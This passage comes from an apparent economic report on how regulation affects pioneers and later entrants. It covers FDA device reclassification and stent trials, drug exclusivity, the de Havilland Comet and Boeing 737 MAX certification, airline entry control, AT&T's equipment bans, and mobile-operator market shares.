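Stern's data cover only Class III, the FDA's category for the riskiest devices. Makers of Class II devices generally need only show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and most Class I devices require little more than registering the factory. In the same industry survey, companies put the average cost of the FDA process at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for Class II.

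The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class once it has a record of use. Rogers compared device types before and after such moves with three groups that had not moved at the time: types that treated similar ailments, types with similar numbers of patents or injuries beforehand, and types that the FDA moved later. Trends in the moved types and the comparison groups were similar before the moves, which makes it more likely that the rule change caused the later differences.

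| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patents filed | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to devices entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Existing device companies entering | About five times as many | No change |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No significant change | Fell |

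The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, a typical device type attracted one brand-new company every ten years, and afterwards it attracted about seven. The estimate also rests on only 12 moves from Class III to Class II. But patents rose too, and other inventors cited the new ones two to three times as often, so companies were not just releasing products they had already developed.

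The price results are less settled. Rogers's 2025 version finds that insurers paid 32% less for outpatient procedures using devices that had moved to Class I. Rogers's 2023 version, which used data from one university hospital system, reports a 40% fall and ties it to moves from Class III to Class II. More competition probably lowered prices, but it's hard to say by how much or for which devices.

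*For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (ProMarket, 2023) reports mixed early results on safety. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, hospitalizations rose but deaths and life-threatening events did not. Hospitalizations may have risen because the devices had become more dangerous, or just because more people were using them.

The fall in injuries after moves to Class I is more surprising. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had helped Class II companies defend themselves in court, so losing that defense gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which fits this explanation because a small company can go bankrupt rather than pay a large claim.

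These results apply to established devices that the FDA had judged safe enough for lighter rules. They are weak evidence of what would happen if the agency relaxed the rules for a new type of heart pump.

Relaxing a rule can also take away the pioneer's advantage. When the FDA moved a device from Class III to Class II, the company that had paid for Class III approval got no refund, and later rivals could enter for about a third of the cost.

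### What stricter testing bought

Grennan and Town found that American testing requirements for coronary stents were about right, although Rogers's findings might suggest that the FDA requires too much testing.

The US system produced much more evidence than the European one. Makers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved, but for only 20% of those sold in Europe and not in the United States. Trials of the FDA-approved stents were also 4.7 times as large, and recruiting the extra patients took about nine months. At the industry's own estimate of $1.6 million a month, the extra recruitment cost around $14 million per stent.

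Grennan and Town found that the stents companies sent for these trials were better on average than other stents when they arrived in Europe, but that doctors were just as unsure about them. This matters because the case that doctors learned from the trials would be weaker if companies had tested only their most predictable stents.

The model estimates that making European trials at least six months longer would raise the combined gains to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5 to 8%. Longer trials would also reduce competition somewhat. Of the stents on sale in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but they made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

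Testing before sale was so valuable partly because doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents. Nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient did. In the model, the gain is 19% if monitoring after sale is as informative as a trial and costs nothing extra. That is an upper limit, but it suggests that a regulator with good monitoring could let followers in sooner.

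### Exclusive periods granted by law

A few months' difference in approval times is small compared with the protection that Congress gives drug companies. Under US law, a drug with a new active ingredient gets five years in which the FDA won't accept an application for a generic copy, or four if the generic company challenges a patent. A drug for a rare disease gets seven years in which the FDA won't approve the same drug from another company for the same disease. These periods reward the first company, and patients and insurers pay for them through higher prices.

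This protection stops copies but not rivals with a different molecule. The second cholesterol drug of a given type gets its own five years, as the first did. A company therefore gets protection for being first with a particular drug, whether or not it was first to treat the disease.

Patents usually last longer. Congress wanted generic companies to challenge weak patents, so since 1984 it has offered the first challenger 180 days in which it shares the market only with the original drug. This reward works partly by discouraging others, since a company that challenges the same patents later gets no exclusive period. Taking a case through trial and appeal costs each side about $6.1 million on average when more than $25 million is at stake.

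Companies that own the original drugs have responded by filing more patents. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) compares Singulair, an asthma drug from 1998, with Esbriet, a lung drug from 2014. Singulair's one patent kept generics away for 14 years. Esbriet's 20 patents should have protected it for almost 19 years, but a generic reached the market after eight. Across all the drugs studied, the average time without generic competition has stayed about the same since the 1980s. More patent challenges have offset the extra patents, and both sides have larger legal bills.

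Device companies in Europe have less protection. *An EU-wide approach to HTA* points out that they have no exclusive rights over their trial data, so a follower can often skip its own trials by claiming that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. Patents on devices are also easier to get around. This makes it riskier for a company to pay for the original trials.

### Do better drugs overtake the first one?

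Later drugs sometimes outsell the first of their type by a wide margin. Tagamet, the first of a new type of ulcer drug, reached the American market in 1977. Zantac arrived six years later with more convenient dosing and fewer interactions with other medicines, and it became the world's best-selling drug. Lipitor was the fifth statin (a type of drug that lowers cholesterol) and came almost ten years after the first, Mevacor. It lowered cholesterol more than its rivals did and later outsold every other drug in the world.

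These examples are famous because the latecomer won, so they don't show how often latecomers win. Many drugs that entered a market fourth or fifth have sold poorly. But the examples do show that neither a long head start nor the FDA's preference for early drugs is enough to protect a pioneer from a clearly better product. Zantac overcame a six-year lead, and an extra 3.6 months of review is a minor handicap by comparison.

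A company that enters late with a better drug may have an easier time winning customers than late entrants selling other products. Trials give doctors a fairly objective way to tell that the later drug is better, and a patient can often switch by getting a new prescription. A patient with an implanted device would need another operation to switch.

### When the first entrant gained

Drugs and devices can both fit one simple model. Stern treats the approval time for the nth product in a category as the sum of two parts, which can be written as

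T(n) = W(n) + U(n)

W(n) is the ordinary wait, which grows with n because the regulator is in less of a hurry once patients have a treatment. U(n) is the extra time the regulator spends working out how to judge the product, and it shrinks or disappears after the first product. The pioneer gets approval faster than its followers if U(1) is small, and slower if U(1) is large.

U(1) is usually small for drugs, because patients swallow, inject, inhale or apply nearly all of them, and almost every company tests them in the same three phases. It is large for devices, because surgeons implant them in hundreds of different ways and the law allows several kinds of study as evidence. W(n) also matters more for drugs, since many treat serious diseases whose sufferers have organized to demand a cure.

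Lighter rules were more likely to help followers without hurting patients when the product was well understood. Rogers found that moving a device to a lower regulatory class early could encourage innovation but also raise the risk of harm, because companies were still discovering how it could fail. For mature devices, lighter rules brought in new companies, and safety stayed the same or improved, partly because of the threat of lawsuits. The stents in Grennan and Town's study were still changing quickly, and doctors had no good way to compare them without clinical trials.

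## What happened to early entrants in aviation?

The FDA usually took longer to review the first high-risk device of its kind because nobody had settled how to judge it. Britain's aviation authorities had the same problem with the first jet airliner, but they approved it under rules written for slower aircraft that flew much lower. The gap in those rules became apparent only after the jet was carrying passengers.

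### The Comet accidents

The de Havilland Comet entered service with the state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on May 2, 1952, more than six years before the Boeing 707. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To keep passengers comfortable in such thin air, the cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight stretched the metal skin and then let it relax. Repeated stretching can crack metal under a load far below what would break it in a single pull, a process engineers call fatigue.

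On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba. BOAC stopped its Comet flights while de Havilland modified everything it suspected, including the engines, the controls and the wings, but did not strengthen the cabin against fatigue. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. The two accidents killed 56 people.

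Government engineers then put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after about 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real and the rest simulated. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights. The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of the Comet that crashed off Elba. Searchers had recovered too little of the Comet lost near Naples for the court to be certain of the cause, but it thought fatigue was possible there too. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of metal near the window corners. Government engineers estimated that the stress at the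 very edge was 43,000, about two-thirds of what would tear the metal in one pull.

De Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin at double its working pressure, more than the 1.33 times that British rules required. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin that passed such a test would be safe from fatigue. In 1953, when the Comet was already in service, de Havilland also ran a fatigue test, and the cabin section lasted 16,000 cycles at working pressure.

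The fatigue test was misleading because the company ran it on the same section it had already used for the strength test. The double pressure in the strength test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure fell again, the stretched metal carried less stress than before, so the corners lasted much longer in the fatigue test than those of an ordinary Comet would have.

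The court did not blame de Havilland and said the company had followed good engineering practice for the time. The regulator first proposed fatigue tests for civil pressure cabins in June 1953, more than a year after the Comet's first passenger flight.

### What rivals could learn

The inquiry made de Havilland's calculations, test results and mistakes public. Any competitor could buy the court's report for eight shillings. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global aviation standards, also covered the accident in its digest. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* lists that digest as a source. British researchers kept testing Comet cabins for years and published their results, including *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows in a Comet Fuselage* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962).

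The lessons also became rules. The court thought that a manufacturer would probably have to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. From July 1956, Britain required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. A follower therefore had to pay for more testing than the pioneer had, but it knew in advance which test to run. It was less clear whether American manufacturers would have to meet the British standard. The transport minister agreed that future British aircraft would generally need a tank test, but called foreign aircraft a different question, according to Hansard (1955), the parliamentary record.

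It is harder to show how much Boeing and Douglas used the Comet findings. The FAA says the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurized cabins wear out. It also contrasts the Comet's "safe-life" design, in which each critical part should last for a set number of flights, with the Boeing 707's "fail-safe" design, in which other parts take the load if one cracks. But it does not claim that Boeing chose this approach because of the Comet. Boeing's prototype first flew in July 1954, more than six months before the court reported, so the inquiry did not influence its basic layout. Boeing still had four years to apply the findings to the production version.

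The industry also learned gradually. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, Boeing had shown regulators that the tailplane design of its earliest 707 models was fail-safe. But in 1977, part of the tail of a later model, a 707-300, broke off from fatigue as the plane was coming in to land.

### Why the 707 and DC-8 won

The Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958 and the Douglas DC-8 in September 1959. Boeing built about 1,000 aircraft of the 707 family, Douglas built 556 DC-8s, and de Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes.

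The first Comet carried only 36 passengers. According to Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, this made it more expensive to run than the best propeller aircraft of the time, although airlines could charge extra for its speed. The DC-8 started with 123 seats, and later versions had up to 251. The cost of flying one seat for one mile on these American jets fell from about 1.7 cents in 1960 to 1.15 cents in 1965.

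Boeing could build a large jet partly because the US military had already paid for much of the work. Boeing had designed jet bombers for the Air Force, using German research on swept wings that one of its engineers saw in 1945. It also developed the 707 alongside a military tanker, which seems to have covered some of the airliner's costs. Douglas had no such program. Both companies entered after de Havilland and outsold it, but by the end of 1960 Douglas had written off $298 million on the DC-8 and Boeing $165 million on the 707.

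The Comet's return helps to separate the effects of safety and aircraft size on the followers' success. The Comet 4, a larger, redesigned model, began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, about three weeks before Pan American's first 707 service. By then de Havilland knew as much about fatigue as anyone. If the followers' main advantage had been knowledge of safety, the Comet 4 should have competed with them on fairly equal terms, but de Havilland sold only 76. BOAC, which knew the Comet better than any other airline, had already ordered 707s in 1956.

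The accidents did damage that better engineering couldn't undo. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, argues that de Havilland had sunk so much money into a flawed early design, and lost so much of its reputation, that it could not switch to the kind of aircraft Boeing was building. Teece puts the Comet's lead at about two years. Measured by dates of first service, the lead was more than six years, but Comets carried paying passengers for only 23 months of that time. Without the accidents, de Havilland might have sold larger Comets for several years before the 707 arrived.

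Once all three aircraft were on sale, the American ones probably succeeded mostly because of their size and range. De Havilland had no established position to defend by then because of the accidents. The followers may have avoided a similar disaster because of what they learned about safety, but those lessons did little to make airlines prefer their aircraft.

### Certifying a changed aircraft

Sixty years later, Boeing was the incumbent, and it was in a hurry to catch up with a rival's newer product.

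An airliner needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. In the United States, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety standards apply, and the manufacturer then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. The FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can apply for an amended certificate. The changed product rule requires the new version to meet current standards, with large exceptions. Older standards can still apply if the FAA judges that the change is not significant, if the change doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. This form of grandfathering can last for decades. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and on March 8,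 2017, it approved the twelfth derivative, the 737 MAX. The MAX kept an older cockpit warning system that would not have met the standard for a new design.

Manufacturers already have good reasons to keep an old design, and the rule adds to them. Mowery puts the cost of developing an entirely new airliner, such as the Boeing 787, at more than $20 billion. Production also gets cheaper with practice, so doubling the number of aircraft built can cut the cost of each by up to 20%.

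### How the 737 MAX took shape

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an all-new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family. Boeing announced its own re-engined aircraft, the MAX, the following month. The A320neo entered service in January 2016 and the MAX in May 2017.

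Airlines also cared about training. A pilot who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course if the FAA judged the two aircraft similar enough. Otherwise the pilot would need simulator training, which is expensive and takes crews off the schedule. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The program's chief engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

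The new engines were larger, and their position on the wing changed how the aircraft handled. In some conditions the nose could rise too easily, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds without redoing the analysis of what would happen if part of it failed. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it.

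Boeing had a warning of this in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least six internal documents recorded the episode between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. More training might have reduced the danger, but it would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines.

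Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

### What investigators found and Congress changed

The committee's Democratic staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors the report identified. The report attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

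The FAA also lacked information that Boeing had, so capture is only part of the explanation. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the 10-second test and did not report it. Boeing also discovered in August 2017 that a warning light meant to alert pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the problem and had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the first crash.

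Other official investigations reached partly different conclusions. Indonesia's final report, in 2019, faulted the design of MCAS but also the repair of the sensor and Lion Air's maintenance. An international panel of regulators concluded the same year that the FAA had assessed changes to the aircraft too separately and should have examined how they worked together.

The rule made similarity to an older aircraft valuable to Boeing, which was already behind, but it did not make Boeing rely on one sensor. Airbus also certified the A320neo as a change to an older aircraft, and nothing comparable happened to it. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

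Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The act also required the FAA to improve how it handles amended certificates.

One provision gave manufacturers two years to win approval for remaining aircraft with old-style cockpit warnings. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX when the deadline came, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. Different warning systems within one family of aircraft would have required extra pilot training, so the old design kept some of its regulatory protection even after two crashes.

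### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Safety rules raised the cost of entering aviation, but for 40 years economic regulation did far more to keep new airlines out of the U.S. market. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 and let it decide which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge.

Entry had been easy before that. Mowery reports that the number of domestic airlines rose from 13 in 1926 to 43 in 1930, then fell to 16 by 1938. The established airlines received their licenses automatically, as truckers had, but a newcomer had to show that the public needed another airline. The board let in some small carriers to serve minor routes, but it never licensed a new trunk airline, one that flew the main routes between large cities. A Senate subcommittee counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic business between 1950 and 1974, and the board granted none.

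This control over entry did not make the airlines especially rich. They could not compete on price, so they competed on service, partly by flying the newest aircraft, and their costs rose until they roughly matched the fares. One study compared the regulated trunk airlines with smaller carriers, including airlines that flew only within California and so escaped the board's control. Between 1946 and 1965, the trunk airlines were the first to introduce all but two of the more than 40 aircraft types in the study. The California airlines adopted new aircraft more slowly and competed harder on price.

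Some of the benefit went to aircraft manufacturers. Airlines that wanted to be first to get a new model paid part of the price in advance, which helped fund its development. Travelers paid for all this through their fares. In 1977 the US General Accounting Office estimated that deregulation would save them $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

### Entry after 1978

A new airline needed two kinds of permission. The board decided whether the market had room for it, and the FAA, which took over safety regulation in 1958, decided whether it could operate safely. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the board's control over routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines still had to meet the FAA's safety requirements and show that they were fit to operate, but they no longer had to show that the public needed them.

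New airlines soon appeared, including Midway in 1979 and People Express in 1981. Southwest, which had flown only within Texas to stay outside the board's control, expanded into other states and became one of the country's largest airlines. Many of the other entrants failed, including People Express, which lasted less than six years.

Several of the old airlines failed too. Braniff went bankrupt in 1982, and Eastern and Pan American shut down in 1991. The survivors kept their customers in other ways, such as frequent-flyer programs and control of gates at busy airports. Fatal accidents became rarer over the same decades, so the country did not have to give up safety to open the market.

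### The conditions behind each result

The Comet's accidents helped followers because a public body investigated them and published its findings while Boeing and Douglas could still change their designs. De Havilland's cooperation made this easier, and the court's decision not to blame the company may have encouraged similar openness in future investigations. But followers gained most from offering airlines a larger aircraft, which they could have done without the accidents.

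Boeing's position in 2011 was almost the reverse. It had an old certificate worth keeping, a rival with a head start, and a customer that would pay less if pilots needed more training. All three gave it a reason to play down how much the aircraft had changed. The arrangement could be safe only if the FAA still found out about important changes, and the FAA depended on Boeing's employees to report them.

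The Civil Aeronautics Board could protect incumbents so completely because its test for a newcomer depended on the airlines already flying. An applicant with excellent aircraft and pilots could still be rejected because the board thought existing service was sufficient. The FAA tested whether the applicant itself could fly safely. This test made entry more expensive, but a company with enough money and skill could pass it.

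## What happened to early entrants in telecoms?

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out by deciding that travelers did not need them. In the American telephone business, the incumbent wrote the rule that kept out rival equipment makers, and the regulator let it stand until 1968. Mobile telephony, which came later, is a better measure of how much a head start helps, because governments decided when each company could enter.

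### How AT&T turned a lead into a monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the main patents kept rivals out until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies then opened, many of them in small towns that the Bell companies had ignored. By 1907 the independents operated nearly half of U.S. telephones. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) describes the Bell monopoly as a century old by 1956, which overlooks this period of competition.

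The Bell companies' parent, AT&T (American Telephone and Telegraph), recovered through its long-distance network, which was far better than the independents' networks. AT&T refused to connect most independents to it, so their customers could call neighbors but usually not someone in a distant city. AT&T also bought many of its competitors. In 1913, under pressure from the Justice Department, it promised to open its long-distance lines to the independents and to stop buying direct competitors. Congress relaxed the limits on telephone mergers in 1921, and by the 1930s AT&T had about four-fifths of American telephones.

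The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Companies needed its permission to build new interstate lines, and they had to file tariffs, which are public lists of prices and conditions. AT&T's tariffs banned customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T made most of the devices it supplied. It could cut off customers who broke this rule. AT&T's own terms of service therefore worked much like a law against its competitors' products.

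### Would outside equipment harm the network?

AT&T had a serious reason for the ban. Customers share a telephone network, so a badly made device can harm people other than its owner. It could put a dangerous voltage on a line that a repair worker is touching, or send a signal strong enough to leak into other people's calls. But AT&T also used this argument against devices that posed neither risk.

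The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and customers had put more than 125,000 into use. After AT&T warned distributors and customers that its tariff banned the device, the maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and hear distorted speech. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. It found no physical damage to the network but counted the muffled sound as harm to the public.

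In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit appeals court set that decision aside. A caller could get the same effect as the Hush-a-Phone by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and AT&T did not object to that. Either way, only the two people on the call would notice. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

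The judges also remarked that the procedure seemed unfair. AT&T could sell a device until the FCC told it to stop, while Hush-A-Phone needed the FCC's permission before selling a competing one. The case took nearly eight years, including more than four between the last oral argument and the FCC's decision. Because the delay hurt only Hush-A-Phone, AT&T had no reason to hurry.

The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's new tariff, filed in 1957, still banned equipment that connected the telephone network to another communications system, but the FCC let it take effect.

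Thomas Carter's Texas company began selling the Carterfone in 1959. An operator placed a telephone handset in the device's cradle, and it passed voices between the telephone and a two-way radio, so someone on an oil rig could talk to the office. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Even so, Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

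Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the dispute over the tariff to the FCC. AT&T argued that it could not take responsibility for the system unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. AT&T could still ban devices that caused real harm, set technical standards, and revise those standards as the network improved. Owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

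The FCC's hearing examiner had wanted to allow the Carterfone but keep the general ban, fearing serious harm to the network. The commissioners struck down the whole ban because keeping it would have placed an improper burden on the makers and users of every other device. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, told History of Computer Communications that the agency also used the case to revisit the policy. By then the ban was hindering the use of computers that sent data by telephone.

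### From protective devices to a published standard

From 1969 AT&T let customers attach outside equipment instead of banning it, but generally only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. Anything that sent dialing signals, including an ordinary telephone, still had to come from the telephone company. The FCC noted a few exceptions for some military installations and for remote or hazardous places.

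This raised rivals' costs. If the protective device rented for $5 a month, a customer who kept an answering machine for five years would pay $300 in rent on top of the machine's price. Customers who got their machine from the telephone company did not pay this charge.

A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1970 that uncontrolled connection could damage the network, so AT&T's worry had some basis. But the panel thought a program of standards and certification could prevent the damage as effectively as protective devices. State regulators were more worried. According to History of Computer Communications, a 1973 study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment concluded that the equipment had clearly reduced the quality of service. The number of cases is hard to interpret, because it counts only those in which something went wrong, and the regulators had to ask AT&T for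 the data.

The FCC adopted a registration program in 1975, and it took full effect in 1977 after legal challenges failed. The FCC published limits on how equipment could affect the network, such as the voltage and signal strength it could put on a line. A manufacturer tested a model against the limits, sent the results to the FCC and received a registration number to print on each unit. Customers could then plug the product into a standard jack without a protective device. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same limits.

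| Period | What a rival manufacturer needed |
|---|---|
| Until 1956 | The telephone company's consent or an order from the FCC |
| 1957–1968 | The same, for any device that linked the network to another system |
| 1969–1977 | A protective device from the telephone company for each customer |
| From 1977 | Test results within the FCC's published limits |

Registration still cost money, but a manufacturer could read the limits before designing a product, and one set of tests covered every copy it sold anywhere in the country. Under the older system, a company could spend eight years winning a case, and the next company would still have to start again. The limits dealt only with harm to the network and to other people. The FCC left buyers to judge how a telephone sounded, so muffled speech was no longer a reason to keep a product off the market.

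Makers of telephones, answering machines and modems could now sell directly to the public. The Hayes Smartmodem, which connected a home computer straight to the telephone line, went on sale in 1981, 25 years after the Hush-A-Phone ruling. AT&T had kept most of the market for two decades after that ruling went against it.

### MCI and long distance

MCI (Microwave Communications, Inc.) entered the long-distance business, which AT&T had once used to weaken independent telephone companies. In 1963 it asked the FCC for permission to run a microwave radio link between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T opposed the application, and the FCC approved it six years later by a vote of four to three.

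MCI still needed AT&T's local companies to connect its calls, and the two fought over this through the 1970s. A government antitrust suit led AT&T to give up its local companies in 1984. Those companies then had to offer every long-distance carrier equal connections, so MCI's customers no longer had to dial an access code before each call. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s.

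### What a head start was worth in mobile telephony

The benefit of entering early is usually hard to separate from the benefit of being a good company, because good companies may choose to enter early. Mobile operators had less choice about when to enter, because they needed a license to use radio frequencies and could get one only when a government offered it.

Bijwaard, Janssen and Maasland (2005), in *Early Mover Advantages*, studied 16 Western European countries in which 42 operators entered against existing ones between 1991 and 2004. Proximus, the mobile arm of Belgium's former state monopoly, provided the data and commissioned the original research. A new operator's market share typically rose quickly and leveled off after about 40 months. Bijwaard and colleagues described this with the equation

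m(t) = γ(1 − e^(−βt))

where m(t) is the operator's market share t months after entry, γ is the share it eventually reaches, and β sets how fast it gets there. If γ is 20% and β is 0.05, the operator has 9% of the market after one year and 18% after four.

The eventual share depended heavily on how many people already had a mobile phone. For an average country with three existing operators, the estimates imply these results:

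| Population with a mobile phone at entry | Entrant's eventual market share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 5% |

Entrants could also expect a smaller share of the market when they faced more incumbents. If 30% of people already had phones, an entrant could expect 34% against one incumbent and 15% against three.

Bijwaard and colleagues concluded that the supply of new customers mattered more than the number of existing operators. People buying their first phone are easier to win than people who have to switch. Entrants did poorly even with new customers at first, partly because their networks were unfinished. They won about 4% of those who signed up in the first month, but 27% of those who signed up in the first 30 months. Entrants could therefore recover from a slow start as long as enough people still had no phone.

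The differences between countries were also large. An entrant in the same position would have ended up with 21% of the market in a country like Austria or Portugal and 9% in one like Sweden. Bijwaard and colleagues suggest that regulators may explain this gap, but so could any other difference between the countries. The study also had no data on prices.

Muck and Heimeshoff (2012), in *First mover advantages in mobile telecommunications*, used a similar model to study 90 later entrants in 33 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They too found that later entrants did better in concentrated markets and worse in markets with more operators. But in their data, these companies could enter too early as well as too late, so the best time to enter was somewhere in the middle of the market's growth.

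The two studies disagree about how quickly followers gained share after entry. Bijwaard and colleagues found that followers reached their eventual share faster when many new customers were signing up. Muck and Heimeshoff found the opposite and took it as strong evidence of a pioneer's advantage. Both results still imply that a company should not enter after nearly everyone has a phone.

Studies of other samples mostly agree that first movers did better. Jakopin and Klein (2012), in *First-mover and incumbency advantages in mobile telecommunications*, found that among 191 operators in 49 countries, first movers and former monopolies had larger market shares and better financial results than later entrants. But the advantage seems to fade. Sung (2014), in *Declining first-mover advantage in mobile telecommunications markets*, found that it shrank over time in 27 OECD countries. Gomez, Lanzolla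 and Maicas (2015) found that among 65 European operators, major changes in technology reduced first movers' market share and profit.

The Greek operator Cosmote shows why it helps to distinguish being first from being the incumbent. It entered the mobile market years after two rivals, but it belonged to the former state telephone monopoly and gained market share much faster than other entrants in the European data. Companies without that background have sometimes done well too. Vodafone won a quarter of Qatar's market within 18 months of entering against a monopoly, according to GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body.

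### Rules that weighed more on the incumbent

European regulators made the former monopolies open their fixed networks to new operators and made mobile networks accept each other's calls at fair prices. Without these duties, a new network's customers could have called only each other.

Regulators also tried to help entrants through termination rates, the fees that one network pays another to complete a call. Many let new operators charge more than incumbents. Suppose an entrant charges 12 cents a minute and an incumbent 10, and each sends the other a million minutes of calls. The entrant receives $20,000 more than it pays. In the models in *Market Penetration and Late Entry in Mobile Telephony* (Hoernig, 2008), the network with the higher rate gains market share and profit.

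Sidak, Vassallo and Sabetti (2017), in *Did Asymmetric Mobile Termination Rates Help Entrants Gain Market Share?*, found that rates favoring entrants made no statistically significant difference to the entrants' long-run market share. They compared 16 operators that entered countries with such rates with 18 that entered under equal rates, and followed each group for about nine years on average. Sidak and colleagues argue that an operator has less reason to cut its costs when higher costs let it charge more.

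The sample is too small to show whether charging more than the incumbent raised or lowered an entrant's market share. By the study's simpler estimate, charging 20% more could have lowered that share by as much as about four percentage points or raised it by as much as about three. A three-point gain would matter a lot to a company with 10% of the market.

The evidence for number portability, which lets customers keep their number when they change operators, looks better. Before it existed, a business that switched had to give every client a new number. The rule normally binds all operators, but the incumbent has the most customers to lose. Faccio and Zingales (2017), in *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, used data from 148 countries to estimate that portability reduced the combined market share of the two largest operators by four percentage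 points, operators' profit margins by four points, and the price of a one-gigabyte data plan by $10 a month.

Countries that require portability may differ in other ways, so the rule may not have caused all of this. Faccio and Zingales also found that regulation was less favorable to competition where more of the operators' executives and directors had held political positions or worked for politicians. This finding fits regulatory capture better than most of the evidence from drugs does.

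An international comparison found that portability lowered prices only where switching took less than five days. An incumbent that handles transfers slowly can therefore obey the rule and still keep much of its advantage. Large operators can also keep customers by making calls within their own network cheaper, since people then want to join the network their friends use.

### Why some leads lasted longer than others

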